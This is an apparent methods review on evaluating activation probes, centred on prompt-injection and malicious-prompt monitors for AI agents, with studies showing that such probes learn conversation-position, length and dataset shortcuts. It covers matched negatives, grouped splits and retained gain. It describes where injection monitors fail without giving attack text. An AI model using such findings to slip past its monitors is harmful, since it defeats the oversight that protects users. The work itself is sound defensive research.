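In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight models and found AUCs of 0.934 to 0.979 when the application, attack type and agent instructions were all new. In one model, the gap between training and test AUC narrowed as they added training data, and they took this as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But a probe that relies on a shortcut can also show no gap if the shortcut works equally well in the training and test data.

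Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a shortcut. They ran six open models in AgentDojo, the environment Dong and colleagues had used, which simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel service. Each case is a moment just before the agent acts, and is positive if the agent has just read injected text. In the standard test, the negatives are other moments from the attacked conversations. These differ from the positives in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

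A baseline can exploit this without using the model's activations or even the words of the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers:

- four for position: how many steps, messages and tool outputs there have been so far, and whether a tool output came last;
- three for length: how long the prompt is, how long the newest tool output is, and how much text the tools have returned in total.

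On the standard test, this baseline had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that were also in the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. The four numbers that describe position reached 0.80 to 0.86 on their own.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with two kinds of matched negative. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the injection's formatting but replaces the malicious request with a harmless notice. Against clean twins, the seven-number baseline's AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 because an injection usually makes the text longer. In familiar applications, the standard probes' median AUC fell from 0.99 on the standard test to 0.87 against clean twins. The probes had therefore learned something about the injection, but much less than one would infer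 from the standard test.

The researchers then trained a new classifier whose negatives included clean twins, look-alikes and the other moments from clean runs. They added positives that contained the malicious request as plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. They also trained the same classifier on the standard data, to separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier. The figures below are medians over the six models, and a case counts as flagged if its predicted probability is above 0.5.

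| Applications | Classifier and training data | AUC against twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Standard probe, standard data | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Familiar | New classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| Familiar | New classifier, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| New | Standard probe, standard data | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 95% |
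| New | New classifier, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New | New classifier, matched data | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% |

In familiar applications, matched training raised the AUC against twins to 0.98. Nearly half of that improvement came from the new classifier, but most of the reduction in false alarms came from the training data. Each alarm sends a tool output to a slower and more expensive check. If 1% of tool outputs contain attacks, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, compared with 74,000 after matched training.

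Each kind of negative mainly reduced false alarms on cases of its own kind. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Adding an equal number of clean moments from other positions reduced false alarms on twins only to 45%, so clean data helped most when it came from the same point in the conversation as the attack.

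In new applications, the new classifier's false alarms stayed low, but the share of plain-text attacks it flagged fell to 58%, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of the problem is the threshold, because the new classifier gives lower scores overall in unfamiliar applications. It was still better than the standard probe at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean twins, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78.

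The benefit of matched training also varied by model. With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean twins, it raised the share of formatted attacks caught in new applications from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 82% on Gemma 4. On the two Nemotron models, the share fell slightly, from 59% to 54% and from 62% to 58%.

The standard probe can be a better monitor than the matched probe if its threshold suits the new application. When Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of that application's normal tool outputs, the standard probe caught a median 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the matched probe caught 74%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so the shortcut causes few false alarms.

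Matching also did not stop word counts from identifying the attacks. A TF-IDF classifier that read only the latest tool output, trained on the same matched data, separated formatted attacks from clean twins with an AUC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications. This is unsurprising, because a clean twin contains none of the attack's stock wording. The probe's AUC was 0.01 lower in familiar applications, at 0.98, and 0.07 lower in new ones, at 0.92. On plain-text attacks, the probe's AUC was higher than the text classifier's, by 0.03 in familiar applications and 0.07 in new ones. The probe's threshold also transferred better to new applications. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks there, compared with 38% for the text classifier.

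### How to make matched cases

A researcher can begin by fitting simple baselines to the existing data to find which statistics separate the classes. For each of those statistics, the dataset needs negative cases that match the positive ones. If formatting predicts the label, for example, the dataset needs negative cases with the formatting typical of positives, and positive cases without it.

The closest matches come from producing both members of a pair in the same way. Kale and Vishwanath ran each task with and without an injection. To check the match on four of the models, they replayed clean runs with the injections inserted. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the resulting prompt matched the one from the attacked run token for token. When a person or a language model has to rewrite a pair, someone else should check that the label changed. Warstadt and colleagues had twenty people judge a sample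 of pairs from each of their datasets, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

Rewriting can introduce a confound. BERT distinguished Kaushik and colleagues' original reviews from the rewritten ones with 77.3% accuracy. This mattered little in their combined data because both positive and negative reviews included originals and rewrites. But if a researcher rewrites only the negative examples, a probe can separate the classes by detecting the rewriting. Rewriting some positive examples without changing their label avoids this.

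The next step is to refit the baselines on the matched data. Their AUC should be close to 0.5, but AUC alone can miss a small, consistent difference. Suppose texts vary from 20 to 2,000 words and every positive is one word longer than its partner. Length then has an AUC barely above 0.5, yet choosing the longer text identifies the positive in every pair. The researcher should therefore also report how often the positive scores higher than its partner, for both the baseline and the probe.

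Both members of a pair should be in the training set or both in the test set. One clean moment can be matched to several attacks, so Kale and Vishwanath dropped test attacks whose matched clean moment was already in the training data. There also have to be enough matched cases to affect training. When Kaushik and colleagues added their 1,707 rewritten reviews to about 19,000 originals, the word-count classifier was 76.2% accurate on rewritten reviews, compared with 87.3% when it was trained on equal numbers of each.

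### What matching leaves uncontrolled

Matched cases control only for the features that someone thought to match. In AgentDojo, for example, attacks on the same application reuse the same bank account or email address, so a probe tested on an application it was trained on may partly be recognising those strings. When matched cases are made by editing existing examples, the edits can also be too narrow. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses cases where several features determine the label but the editors change only a few of them. A classifier trained on such edits may not learn to use the other features.

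Using few templates is another weakness, even with many cases. Kale and Vishwanath made their training look-alikes in only one of six attack formats. Their classifier flagged 11% of look-alikes in that format in familiar applications, but 49% in two other formats. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that changing the prompts used to build a probe for evaluation awareness can reverse the apparent relationship between that awareness and model size. Averaging over more prompts helps, but adding test items does not. Researchers who can build only a few hundred matched cases should therefore spread them over many templates.

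Matched data may also differ from real traffic. Injections in AgentDojo appear at predictable points, which may not be true elsewhere, so the position shortcut may be stronger there than in practice. Real emails and documents also contain many harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath left these out of the training data, and their matched classifier wrongly flagged 33% of them in familiar applications and 15% in new ones. How much these false alarms matter depends on how common such instructions are, which developers can find out only by running the monitor on ordinary traffic.

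## Splitting the data so that test entities are new

Even if a researcher matches the cases well, a probe may still recognise entities from its training data. Preventing this depends on how the researcher splits the records between the training and test sets.

A dataset might have 50 records from each of 20 people, ten with a disease and ten healthy, with each record labeled by its person's disease status. If the representation encodes only identity, it could consist of 20 numbers, with a 1 in the person's position and 0 everywhere else. A random ten-fold split puts about 45 of each person's records in the training set and five in the test set. A linear probe can then learn which ten positions go with the disease and label every test record correctly, but nothing it learned would help it classify a twenty-first person.

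### What will be new in use

The right split depends on how people will use the probe. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should relate to the training data in the same way that data in actual use will. A diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so all of one patient's records should go on the same side of the split. A safety monitor may have to handle new applications, new kinds of attack, or both at once. For the last of these, the test cases should be new in both respects.

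Once the researcher has chosen the unit, every record needs an identifier for it, and the software has to assign whole units to folds. Checking the identifiers before the split can catch duplicates, such as a patient who enrolled twice or a document that appears in two datasets under different names.

Some records involve two entities. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) studied classifiers that take the vectors of two words and predict whether the first is a kind of the second, as a dog is a kind of animal. If "animal" is the second word in many positive training pairs, a classifier can learn to label any pair ending in "animal" as positive, whatever the first word is. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation.

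To stop a classifier from recognising words it saw in training, the researcher has to keep every word in the test pairs out of the training pairs. If 80% of the words go to training and the pairs are spread evenly, 64% of pairs have both words in the training vocabulary, 4% have both in the test vocabulary, and the researcher has to discard the other 32%. Withholding entities leaves other confounds in place, though, and a classifier can still succeed without comparing the two words in a pair. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned whether a single word is a typical name for a category, and that shortcut also works on new words.

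Some models are used on entities that were in their training data. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate this case in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, where Varoquaux gives the example of a method that forecasts a patient's condition from continuous measurements and may reasonably adapt to that patient. The test should then withhold the patient's future measurements, not the whole patient. A random split would still make the test too easy, because the training data could include measurements taken moments before and after a test measurement. The same problem arises with predictions of brain activity, discussed later. The baseline should also use the patient's identity. Otherwise a probe that has only learned each patient's usual label will appear to improve on the baseline.

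Little also defends record-wise splits, which ignore identity, in some diagnostic studies. Suppose each record comes from a randomly chosen member of a fixed group of people. One person's records then resemble each other, but all records are still independent draws from the same distribution, so a random split gives training and test sets that share it. Withholding all of one person's records gives the two sets different distributions. The training data may contain nothing like that person's records, so a low score may mean that the probe lacked relevant examples, rather than that its high score on the random split came from recognising people.

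The statistical argument is correct, but it assumes that future records will come from the same people. If new patients will arrive, the test needs to measure the difference between them and the training patients. Little's point about missing examples is stronger when there are few people. A probe that fails on the twentieth person after training on 19 might succeed after training on 2,000, so its failure doesn't prove that the representation lacks the property. Little also points out that withholding people cannot remove a confound that new people share. If the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a classifier can use signs of age to tell the groups apart, even in people it has never seen.

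### Evidence from brain recordings and hop tests

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often cut each recording into segments of a few seconds, so a few dozen people can yield thousands of records. Brookshire and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a neural network to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. When they split two-second segments at random, the network was 99.8% accurate. On new people it was 53.0% accurate, with a 95% interval of 43.1% to 64.8%, so it may have done no better than chance. The people with dementia were also ten years older on average, so even a high score on new people would not have shown that the network detected the disease.

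A second experiment used recordings from 14 people with epilepsy, and the network had to decide whether each segment contained a seizure. Everyone had segments with and without seizures, so recognising the person did not reveal the label. Accuracy still fell from 79.1% on a random split to 65.1% on new people. One seizure produces many similar segments, and the signs of a seizure may differ between people, so researchers need to withhold whole entities even when the label varies within them. Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 published studies and found that only 17 clearly withheld whole entities.

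Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 models to compare ways of splitting EEG data. With random splits, three of their four network designs reached nearly 100% accuracy on two tasks: detecting Parkinson's disease, and distinguishing between people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people. When they instead tested on people withheld from training, using ten folds, the best design had a median accuracy of 85.4% on the Parkinson's task and 58.1% on the dementia task, counting each class equally. The drop was much smaller for classifying real and imagined fist movements, where every person contributed examples of all four classes.

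The same problem affects other kinds of measurement. Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, tried to predict whether people who had had knee surgery feared another injury, using 623 recordings of sideways hops by 72 of them. A classifier built from many decision trees scored 91% on a random split and 66% on new people. Logistic regression scored 70% and 64%. Flexible classifiers evidently gained more from recognising people, but linear ones gained too. These classifiers used only ten features, whereas a linear probe on thousands of activations has far more room to learn to recognise individuals.

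### Choosing the folds

Leave-one-entity-out has a serious flaw, although it seems the natural choice when there are few entities, since each probe trains on all but one. In the 20-person example, ten people have the disease and ten don't, so withholding any one person leaves nine people with the same label and ten with the opposite label. A predictor that always outputs the majority label of its training data is therefore wrong about every person and scores 0%.

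A probe that has learned only identity does no better. The withheld person's number was 0 throughout training, so a penalised probe gives it no weight, and the prediction for that person comes from the offset alone. In ridge regression with an unpenalised offset, that prediction is exactly the share of positive records in the training data:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{450}{950} \approx 0.474 \ \text{(positive person)}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{500}{950} \approx 0.526 \ \text{(negative person)}.$$

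Every positive record scores below every negative one, so the AUC over all 1,000 predictions is 0. Someone who expected an AUC of 0.5 by chance might conclude that the representation contains a strong but reversed signal.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) demonstrated the effect for single records in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions stay further from the training average, averaged 0.48. Strong penalties pull predictions towards that average, and the strongest reduced the AUC to 0. Leave-one-out can therefore also mislead a researcher who uses it to choose a penalty. In data on complications of cancer immunotherapy, it favoured penalties at least 10,000 times weaker than a corrected version did.

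The correction is to remove one randomly chosen training record of the opposite class whenever a record is withheld. This also works with entities. If the researcher drops a healthy person whenever a person with the disease is withheld, and a person with the disease whenever a healthy person is withheld, every training set has nine of each. The identity probe then outputs 0.5 for everyone, and its AUC is 0.5. Grouped k-fold can achieve the same balance without dropping anyone. With five folds, each containing two people with the disease and two healthy people, every training set has eight of each.

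Exact balance is often impossible, because entities have different numbers of records or a mixture of labels. The researcher should then estimate chance accuracy by simulation. When each entity has a single label, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among whole entities, reruns the entire procedure, and repeats this many times. In the 20-person example, every such rerun of leave-one-entity-out gives 0% again. With a real representation, the average accuracy across reruns will often be between 0% and 50%, and the accuracy with the true labels should exceed that average.

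The table compares the main schemes as estimates of performance on new entities. The last column leaves out any tuning.

| Scheme | Bias | Variance | Probes to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold | Too high if the probe can recognise entities | Looks small, because every fold contains the same entities | 10 |
| Leave-one-entity-out | Nearly full training set, but its label balance shifts against the withheld entity | Each fold's score depends on one entity | One per entity |
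| Grouped five-fold | Slightly low, because each probe trains on about 80% of entities | Depends on which entities share a fold; repeating with new groupings helps | 5 per repeat |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Suits use on a new source; too low if new entities will come from familiar sources | Often large, because there are few datasets and they differ widely | One per dataset |

Experts disagree about leave-one-out. Varoquaux advises against it and recommends many repeated splits with test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. Del Pup and colleagues recommend withholding one person at a time for datasets of up to 50 people, partly because test groups drawn from so few people cannot be representative. Their advice is for neural networks, which are slow to train. A linear probe is fast enough to refit on hundreds of groupings, so repeated grouped folds with balanced classes are usually the better default.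 The smaller training sets may not reduce accuracy much. In the hop study, training on about 48 people gave accuracies of 62% to 67% across ten classifiers, compared with 63% to 69% after training on 71. Repetition only averages out the variation caused by how people are grouped. The example still has only 20 people, and they may not be typical.

### Fitting and choosing inside the training folds

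Any step fitted to the data can leak information from the test entities into the probe, even if the final split separates training and test entities. These steps include scaling the activations, compressing them to fewer directions, and removing confounds as discussed earlier. The researcher should fit each step only on the training records in a fold, then apply it unchanged to the test records.

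Feature selection needs the most care because it uses the labels. Suppose a representation of the 20 people has 4,096 independent activations, and each is equally likely to be high or low for any person, regardless of disease. A given activation has a 0.04% chance of agreeing with the labels, in one direction or the other, for at least 18 of the 20 people. But the chance that at least one of the 4,096 does is about 80%. A researcher who picks such an activation using all 20 people and then runs leave-one-entity-out will report at least 90% accuracy from noise.

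Karbalaie and colleagues scaled their features inside each fold, but they had already chosen ten of 624 features by ranking them on the pooled data. They argue that this introduced no bias because they fixed the ten features before cross-validation. But if the pooled data included the people they later tested on, those people's labels influenced the ranking, and the 66% on new people may still be too high.

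Choosing a layer and a penalty calls for a second, inner round of cross-validation, a design known as nested cross-validation. For each outer fold, the researcher should:

1. Set aside the test entities.
2. Divide the remaining entities into inner folds, again keeping each entity's records together.
3. Train a probe for every combination of layer and penalty, and find the combination with the best average score on the inner validation entities.
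4. Refit that combination on all the entities outside the test fold, and score it once on the test entities.

The baseline goes through the same steps with its own settings. The inner folds also have to be grouped by entity, because a random inner split would favour whichever layer and penalty make entities easiest to recognise. The outer test would then underestimate what a better choice could achieve. The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the final score measures the whole procedure, not any particular layer.

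Del Pup and colleagues measured how omitting the inner loop can affect reported accuracy. Training a neural network takes many passes through the data, and researchers commonly decide when to stop by monitoring the error on data outside the training set. Many EEG studies use the error on the same person whose results they later report. In leave-one-person-out tests of Parkinson's detection, this practice gave a median accuracy of 100% for a larger network, DeepConvNet, and 99.4% for a smaller one, ShallowConvNet. When data from other people determined the stopping point, the medians fell to about 82% and 88%, so the smaller network was more accurate. The ranking also reversed on the dementia task, where EEGNet fell from 94% to about 60% and ShallowConvNet from 88% to about 63%.

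The stopping rule could have such a large effect because each person in these tasks has only one label, and training could stop when the network happened to predict it. Picking the best of 32 layers separately for each withheld person can inflate a probe's score in the same way.

Karbalaie and colleagues found differences of at most two points between nested and ordinary leave-one-person-out cross-validation. Their ordinary version used default settings without tuning, so it had no selection bias for nesting to correct. The small differences therefore aren't evidence that nesting is unnecessary.

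Nesting multiplies the number of training runs. Withholding one person for testing and another for validation, in every combination, takes 6,480 runs per network for the 81 people in the Parkinson's data. Del Pup and colleagues recommend this full design only for 20 people or fewer. For up to 50 people, they suggest ten inner folds for each person withheld for testing, and for more than 50, ten outer and ten inner folds, which always take 100 runs. Computation is rarely an obstacle for linear probes. With 32 layers, five penalties, five outer folds and four inner folds, a researcher fits 3,200 small probes and then refits five.

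### Related entities on both sides of the split

Withholding an entity is a weaker test if a closely related one stays in the training data. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) tried to predict which runs of AI agents would fail. The baseline was a logistic regression on four counts, including the numbers of steps and tool calls in a run. Zhao added features that summarised which earlier steps each step relied on. The study tested what these features add to simple statistics, as one would for activations, though the features are not activations themselves.

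The runs came from six collections, three of them from coding tasks. Zhao first trained on five collections and tested on the sixth, a coding collection called SWE-Gym. The combined features had an AUC of 0.590, and the baseline alone had 0.359. When Zhao also withheld the other two coding collections from training, the combined features fell to 0.343 while the baseline changed little, to 0.339, so the gain shrank from 0.231 to 0.004. An AUC this far below 0.5 also means that the pattern learned from the other collections was misleading for SWE-Gym.

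Some of the fall may come from having less training data. Withholding the related collections cut the training data from 2,738 runs to 1,538, and the study has no control that separates the effect of having fewer runs from the effect of losing related ones. A researcher could check by removing 1,200 runs at random, leaving some of the related ones in. The effect also varied between collections. For OpenHands, another coding collection, the combined features scored 0.696 with the related collections in the training data and 0.698 without them.

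Related examples can also occur within a single collection. Agents had often attempted the same task several times, and when Zhao kept all attempts at a task in the same fold, the gain on the SWE-agent collection fell from 0.085 to −0.011. Both figures are uncertain because only five of the collection's 35 tasks had any successful run, but a positive gain that disappears when attempts are grouped by task is not reliable.

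Whether to withhold related datasets together also depends on the intended use. If a monitor will run on a new coding dataset after training on similar ones, withholding one dataset at a time gives a fair estimate. If it will run on a new kind of task, the researcher should withhold the whole family of related datasets.

### Averaging folds or pooling them

Each fold produces its own probe, and the probes may use different score scales. Suppose one probe gives its test positives 0.9 and 0.8 and its negatives 0.7 and 0.6, while another gives its positives 0.4 and 0.3 and its negatives 0.2 and 0.1. Each ranks its own cases perfectly, so the mean AUC is 1. If the researcher pools all eight scores and computes a single AUC, the positive scores higher than the negative in only 12 of 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

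In *Latent Undertow*, a study of how typos affect probes for malicious prompts, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found a gap of this kind. They held out each of 29 datasets in turn, but could compute a separate AUC for only the seven that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. The results below are for prompts without added typos.

| Probe | Mean of seven AUCs | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 |
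| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention-weighted, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 |

The attention-weighted probe had the highest mean AUC, while the linear probe on 16 tokens had the highest pooled AUC. David and colleagues attribute the gap to scores that are not comparable across folds. The seven probes may use different scales, or any single probe may score some datasets higher than others. Withholding several datasets together and scoring them all with one probe would help distinguish these explanations. The distinction matters in practice because a deployed monitor is a single probe that scores data from many sources.

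Pooling can also make a probe look better than it is. A probe could give every prompt in one dataset a score of 0.8 and every prompt in another a score of 0.2. If the datasets are the same size, and the first is 95% malicious and the second 95% harmless, the pooled AUC is 0.95, even though the probe cannot distinguish malicious from harmless prompts within either dataset.

Mean AUC is therefore the better measure of whether a probe ranks cases correctly within a new dataset, provided that each test fold has enough cases of both classes. It gives a dataset of 546 prompts the same weight as one of 15,000, so researchers should also report the AUC for each dataset. If a monitor has a fixed alarm threshold, they should choose it without using the withheld datasets, then report the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts flagged in each withheld dataset. These figures use the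 22 datasets that have only one class, and they can reveal failures that AUC misses. At a threshold of 0.5, all five types of probe David and colleagues tested flagged more than 97% of the prompts in one entirely harmless dataset.

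## How much of the gain survives on new entities

A probe's score usually falls when the test entities are new, but its gain may not. The baseline can also depend on familiar entities. A word-count classifier, for instance, can learn the names and stock phrases of the datasets it trained on. Retained gain measures how much of the representation's advantage is left:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_R^{\text{new}} - S_B^{\text{new}}}{S_R^{\text{random}} - S_B^{\text{random}}}.$$

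Here $S_R$ is the score with the representation and $S_B$ is the baseline's score, on new entities or on a random split. A value of 1 means the whole gain survived, and 0 means none of it did.

The researcher has to retrain and rescore the baseline on the new split. Suppose the representation scores 0.95 on a random split and 0.80 on new entities, while the baseline scores 0.85 on the random split. The result depends on how far the baseline falls:

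| | Random split | New entities, weak baseline | New entities, strong baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gain | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Retained gain | | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The representation's score drops by 0.15 in both cases, but its gain nearly doubles in one and almost disappears in the other. Reusing the old baseline score of 0.85 would give a gain of −0.05, which is wrong in both cases.

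Some studies rescore the baseline, as Kale and Vishwanath did for new applications. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether probes could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. Every analysis grouped each human text with the AI texts derived from it and kept the groups intact in cross-validation. Classifiers that counted short word sequences also separated human from AI texts well, so the probes' success on new groups did not alone show that they had detected anything beyond wording.

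The ratio is unstable when the gain on the random split is small. If the gains are 0.02 on the random split and 0.03 on new entities, the retained gain is 1.5, but an error of 0.01 in each could move the ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 4. Gains are often this small when the baseline is near the top of the scale, because a baseline with an AUC of 0.98 leaves room for a gain of only 0.02. If both gains are negative, the ratio is positive but meaningless. Researchers should therefore report all four scores, and give the ratio only when the gain on the random split is clearly above zero. The same calculation works for the conditional gain, with $S_R$ as the score of the baseline and representation together.

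### Malicious prompts from new datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much worse probes for detecting malicious prompts perform on datasets they were not trained on. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless text such as company emails. Fomin merged two similar datasets about extracting passwords, then withheld each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from four language models.

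| Model | AUC, random folds | AUC, withheld datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The scores on withheld datasets are probably slightly too high, because Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by accuracy on those same datasets. Detection rates also varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks. David and colleagues repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and found that the standard deviation of accuracy was 25 to 30 percentage points across withheld datasets, compared with about 1 point across random folds.

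Recognising the dataset would have been a very effective shortcut on the random split, because 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Fomin trained a classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and 89.1% from raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, because average accuracy across five datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was new.

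To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, $w_j$, with its weight after withholding dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets and falls to 0.4 without one of them, its coefficient retention is 0.2. This measures how stable a weight is, whereas retained gain compares scores. Fomin classed features with a coefficient retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that rule, 14 of the 50 SAE features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

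Low coefficient retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, because weight can shift between correlated features when the training data change, even if the probe's predictions stay much the same. When Fomin removed all 14 features from the Llama probe, its mean AUC on withheld datasets with both classes barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. The remaining features could evidently replace them, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the drop.

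Fomin also tried seven fixes. One trained a network to detect malicious prompts while making the source dataset hard to recognise, and another projected out the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Four changed the weight given to datasets, attack types or classes, and the last removed the 22 shortcut features from the Gemma probe. The best improved the overall result on withheld datasets by 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 1.75, so none came close to closing the gap.

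The projection was the worst, raising accuracy by 21.4 points on a dataset of email attacks but lowering it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Projecting out 16 random directions made almost no difference. The projection probably removed real signal, as confound regression can, because the directions that identify an entirely malicious dataset are likely to include some that identify malicious prompts in general.

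These results all measure drops in score. Fomin did not train a baseline on simple statistics under both splits, so the gain is unknown on either. Suppose a word-count baseline had an AUC of 0.98 on the random split. If its AUC fell to 0.80 on new datasets, the Llama probe's gain over it would have grown from 0.016 to 0.112. If its AUC fell only to 0.90, the gain would have shrunk to 0.012.

The study compares the probe with detectors that read only text, but other developers had trained these on other data. Withholding a dataset from the probe doesn't change their scores, and their own training data may overlap with the test prompts. Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false-alarm rate matched that of one detector, LlamaGuard, at 3.0%. The probe then caught 60.4% of indirect injections, compared with LlamaGuard's 27.4%, but only 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with LlamaGuard's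 97.4%. These results can help someone choose between the two tools, but measuring what the activations add to the text would require a text classifier trained on the same datasets as the probe.

### Learner essays in new corpora

The study of language learners did rescore its baseline on new corpora. The three length features scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on new corpora. The probes' gains over them, mentioned earlier, were 0.141 and 0.043, which gives a retained gain of about 0.30. That may be too high. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report an average of 0.379 for the probes on new corpora, but the seven models in their results table average about 0.359. With that figure, the gain on new corpora is 0.023, about a sixth of the original gain.

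The results for linear regression suggest that some of the loss came from how they fitted the probes, though they conclude that the probes had learned the peculiarities of each corpus. The table gives linear regression's gain over the baseline, averaged over layers.

| Embedding model | Length of vector | Gain, random split | Gain, new corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0.3B | 768 | 0.164 | 0.049 |
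| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.178 | 0.065 |
| E5 Large | 1,024 | 0.142 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.184 | −0.013 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.085 | −0.088 |
| E5 Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.013 | −0.051 |
| Llama Nemotron 8B | 4,096 | 0.040 | −0.057 |

The three models with the shortest vectors kept a positive gain, and the other four lost theirs entirely. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used the same penalty for every model, so the longer vectors may have caused overfitting, as in Tayebi Arasteh's study. Other differences between the models may also matter. The activations of Qwen3 8B clearly contained information that linear regression missed, since a small neural network trained on the same activations averaged 0.406 on new corpora, compared with 0.248 for linear regression and 0.336 for the baseline.

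The table also shows that the ratio can be unstable. For E5 Mistral, the retained gain is about −4, which indicates little except that the original gain was tiny.

### Moral judgements and memorised text

A gain can also survive almost intact. For *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which one or two mild words change whether an act seems moral. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The pairs followed four constructions, which varied the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the changed words.

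On the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the probe averaged 84.8% accuracy on new constructions, compared with 59.8% for a word-count classifier. On familiar constructions, the probe averaged 85.8% and the classifier 63%. The probe's gain was about 23 points on familiar constructions and 25 on new ones, a retained gain (new divided by familiar) of 1.1. With only 400 sentences, this difference is too small to show that the gain grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

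Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral value from context, but the word-count baseline is too weak to establish that. It cannot connect "protect", the changed word in one construction, with "safe", the changed word in another, or "humiliate" with "hurt". Static word embeddings can, so averaged word vectors might also transfer. They would probably struggle with some pairs, such as giving bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one, where the first seems better although "hungry" is the less pleasant word. Scoring averaged word vectors on the withheld constructions would show how much of the 25 points they account for.

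Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a probe can recognise that a model has memorised a text the probe was not trained on. They paired memorised texts, such as the MIT software licence, with paraphrases that the model had not memorised. They trained a probe on all but one pair and tested it on the remaining pair. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with two unmemorised paraphrases of each text and subtracted this accuracy from the accuracy on the original pairs. The average difference was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B.

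These differences are not gains over a baseline, and much of the effect does not depend on memorisation. On a set of seven texts, the difference was 0.323 for the trained Pythia model and 0.188 for an untrained copy, which cannot have memorised anything. The last layer gives better evidence of memorisation, with a difference of 0.241 for the trained model and −0.042 for the untrained one.

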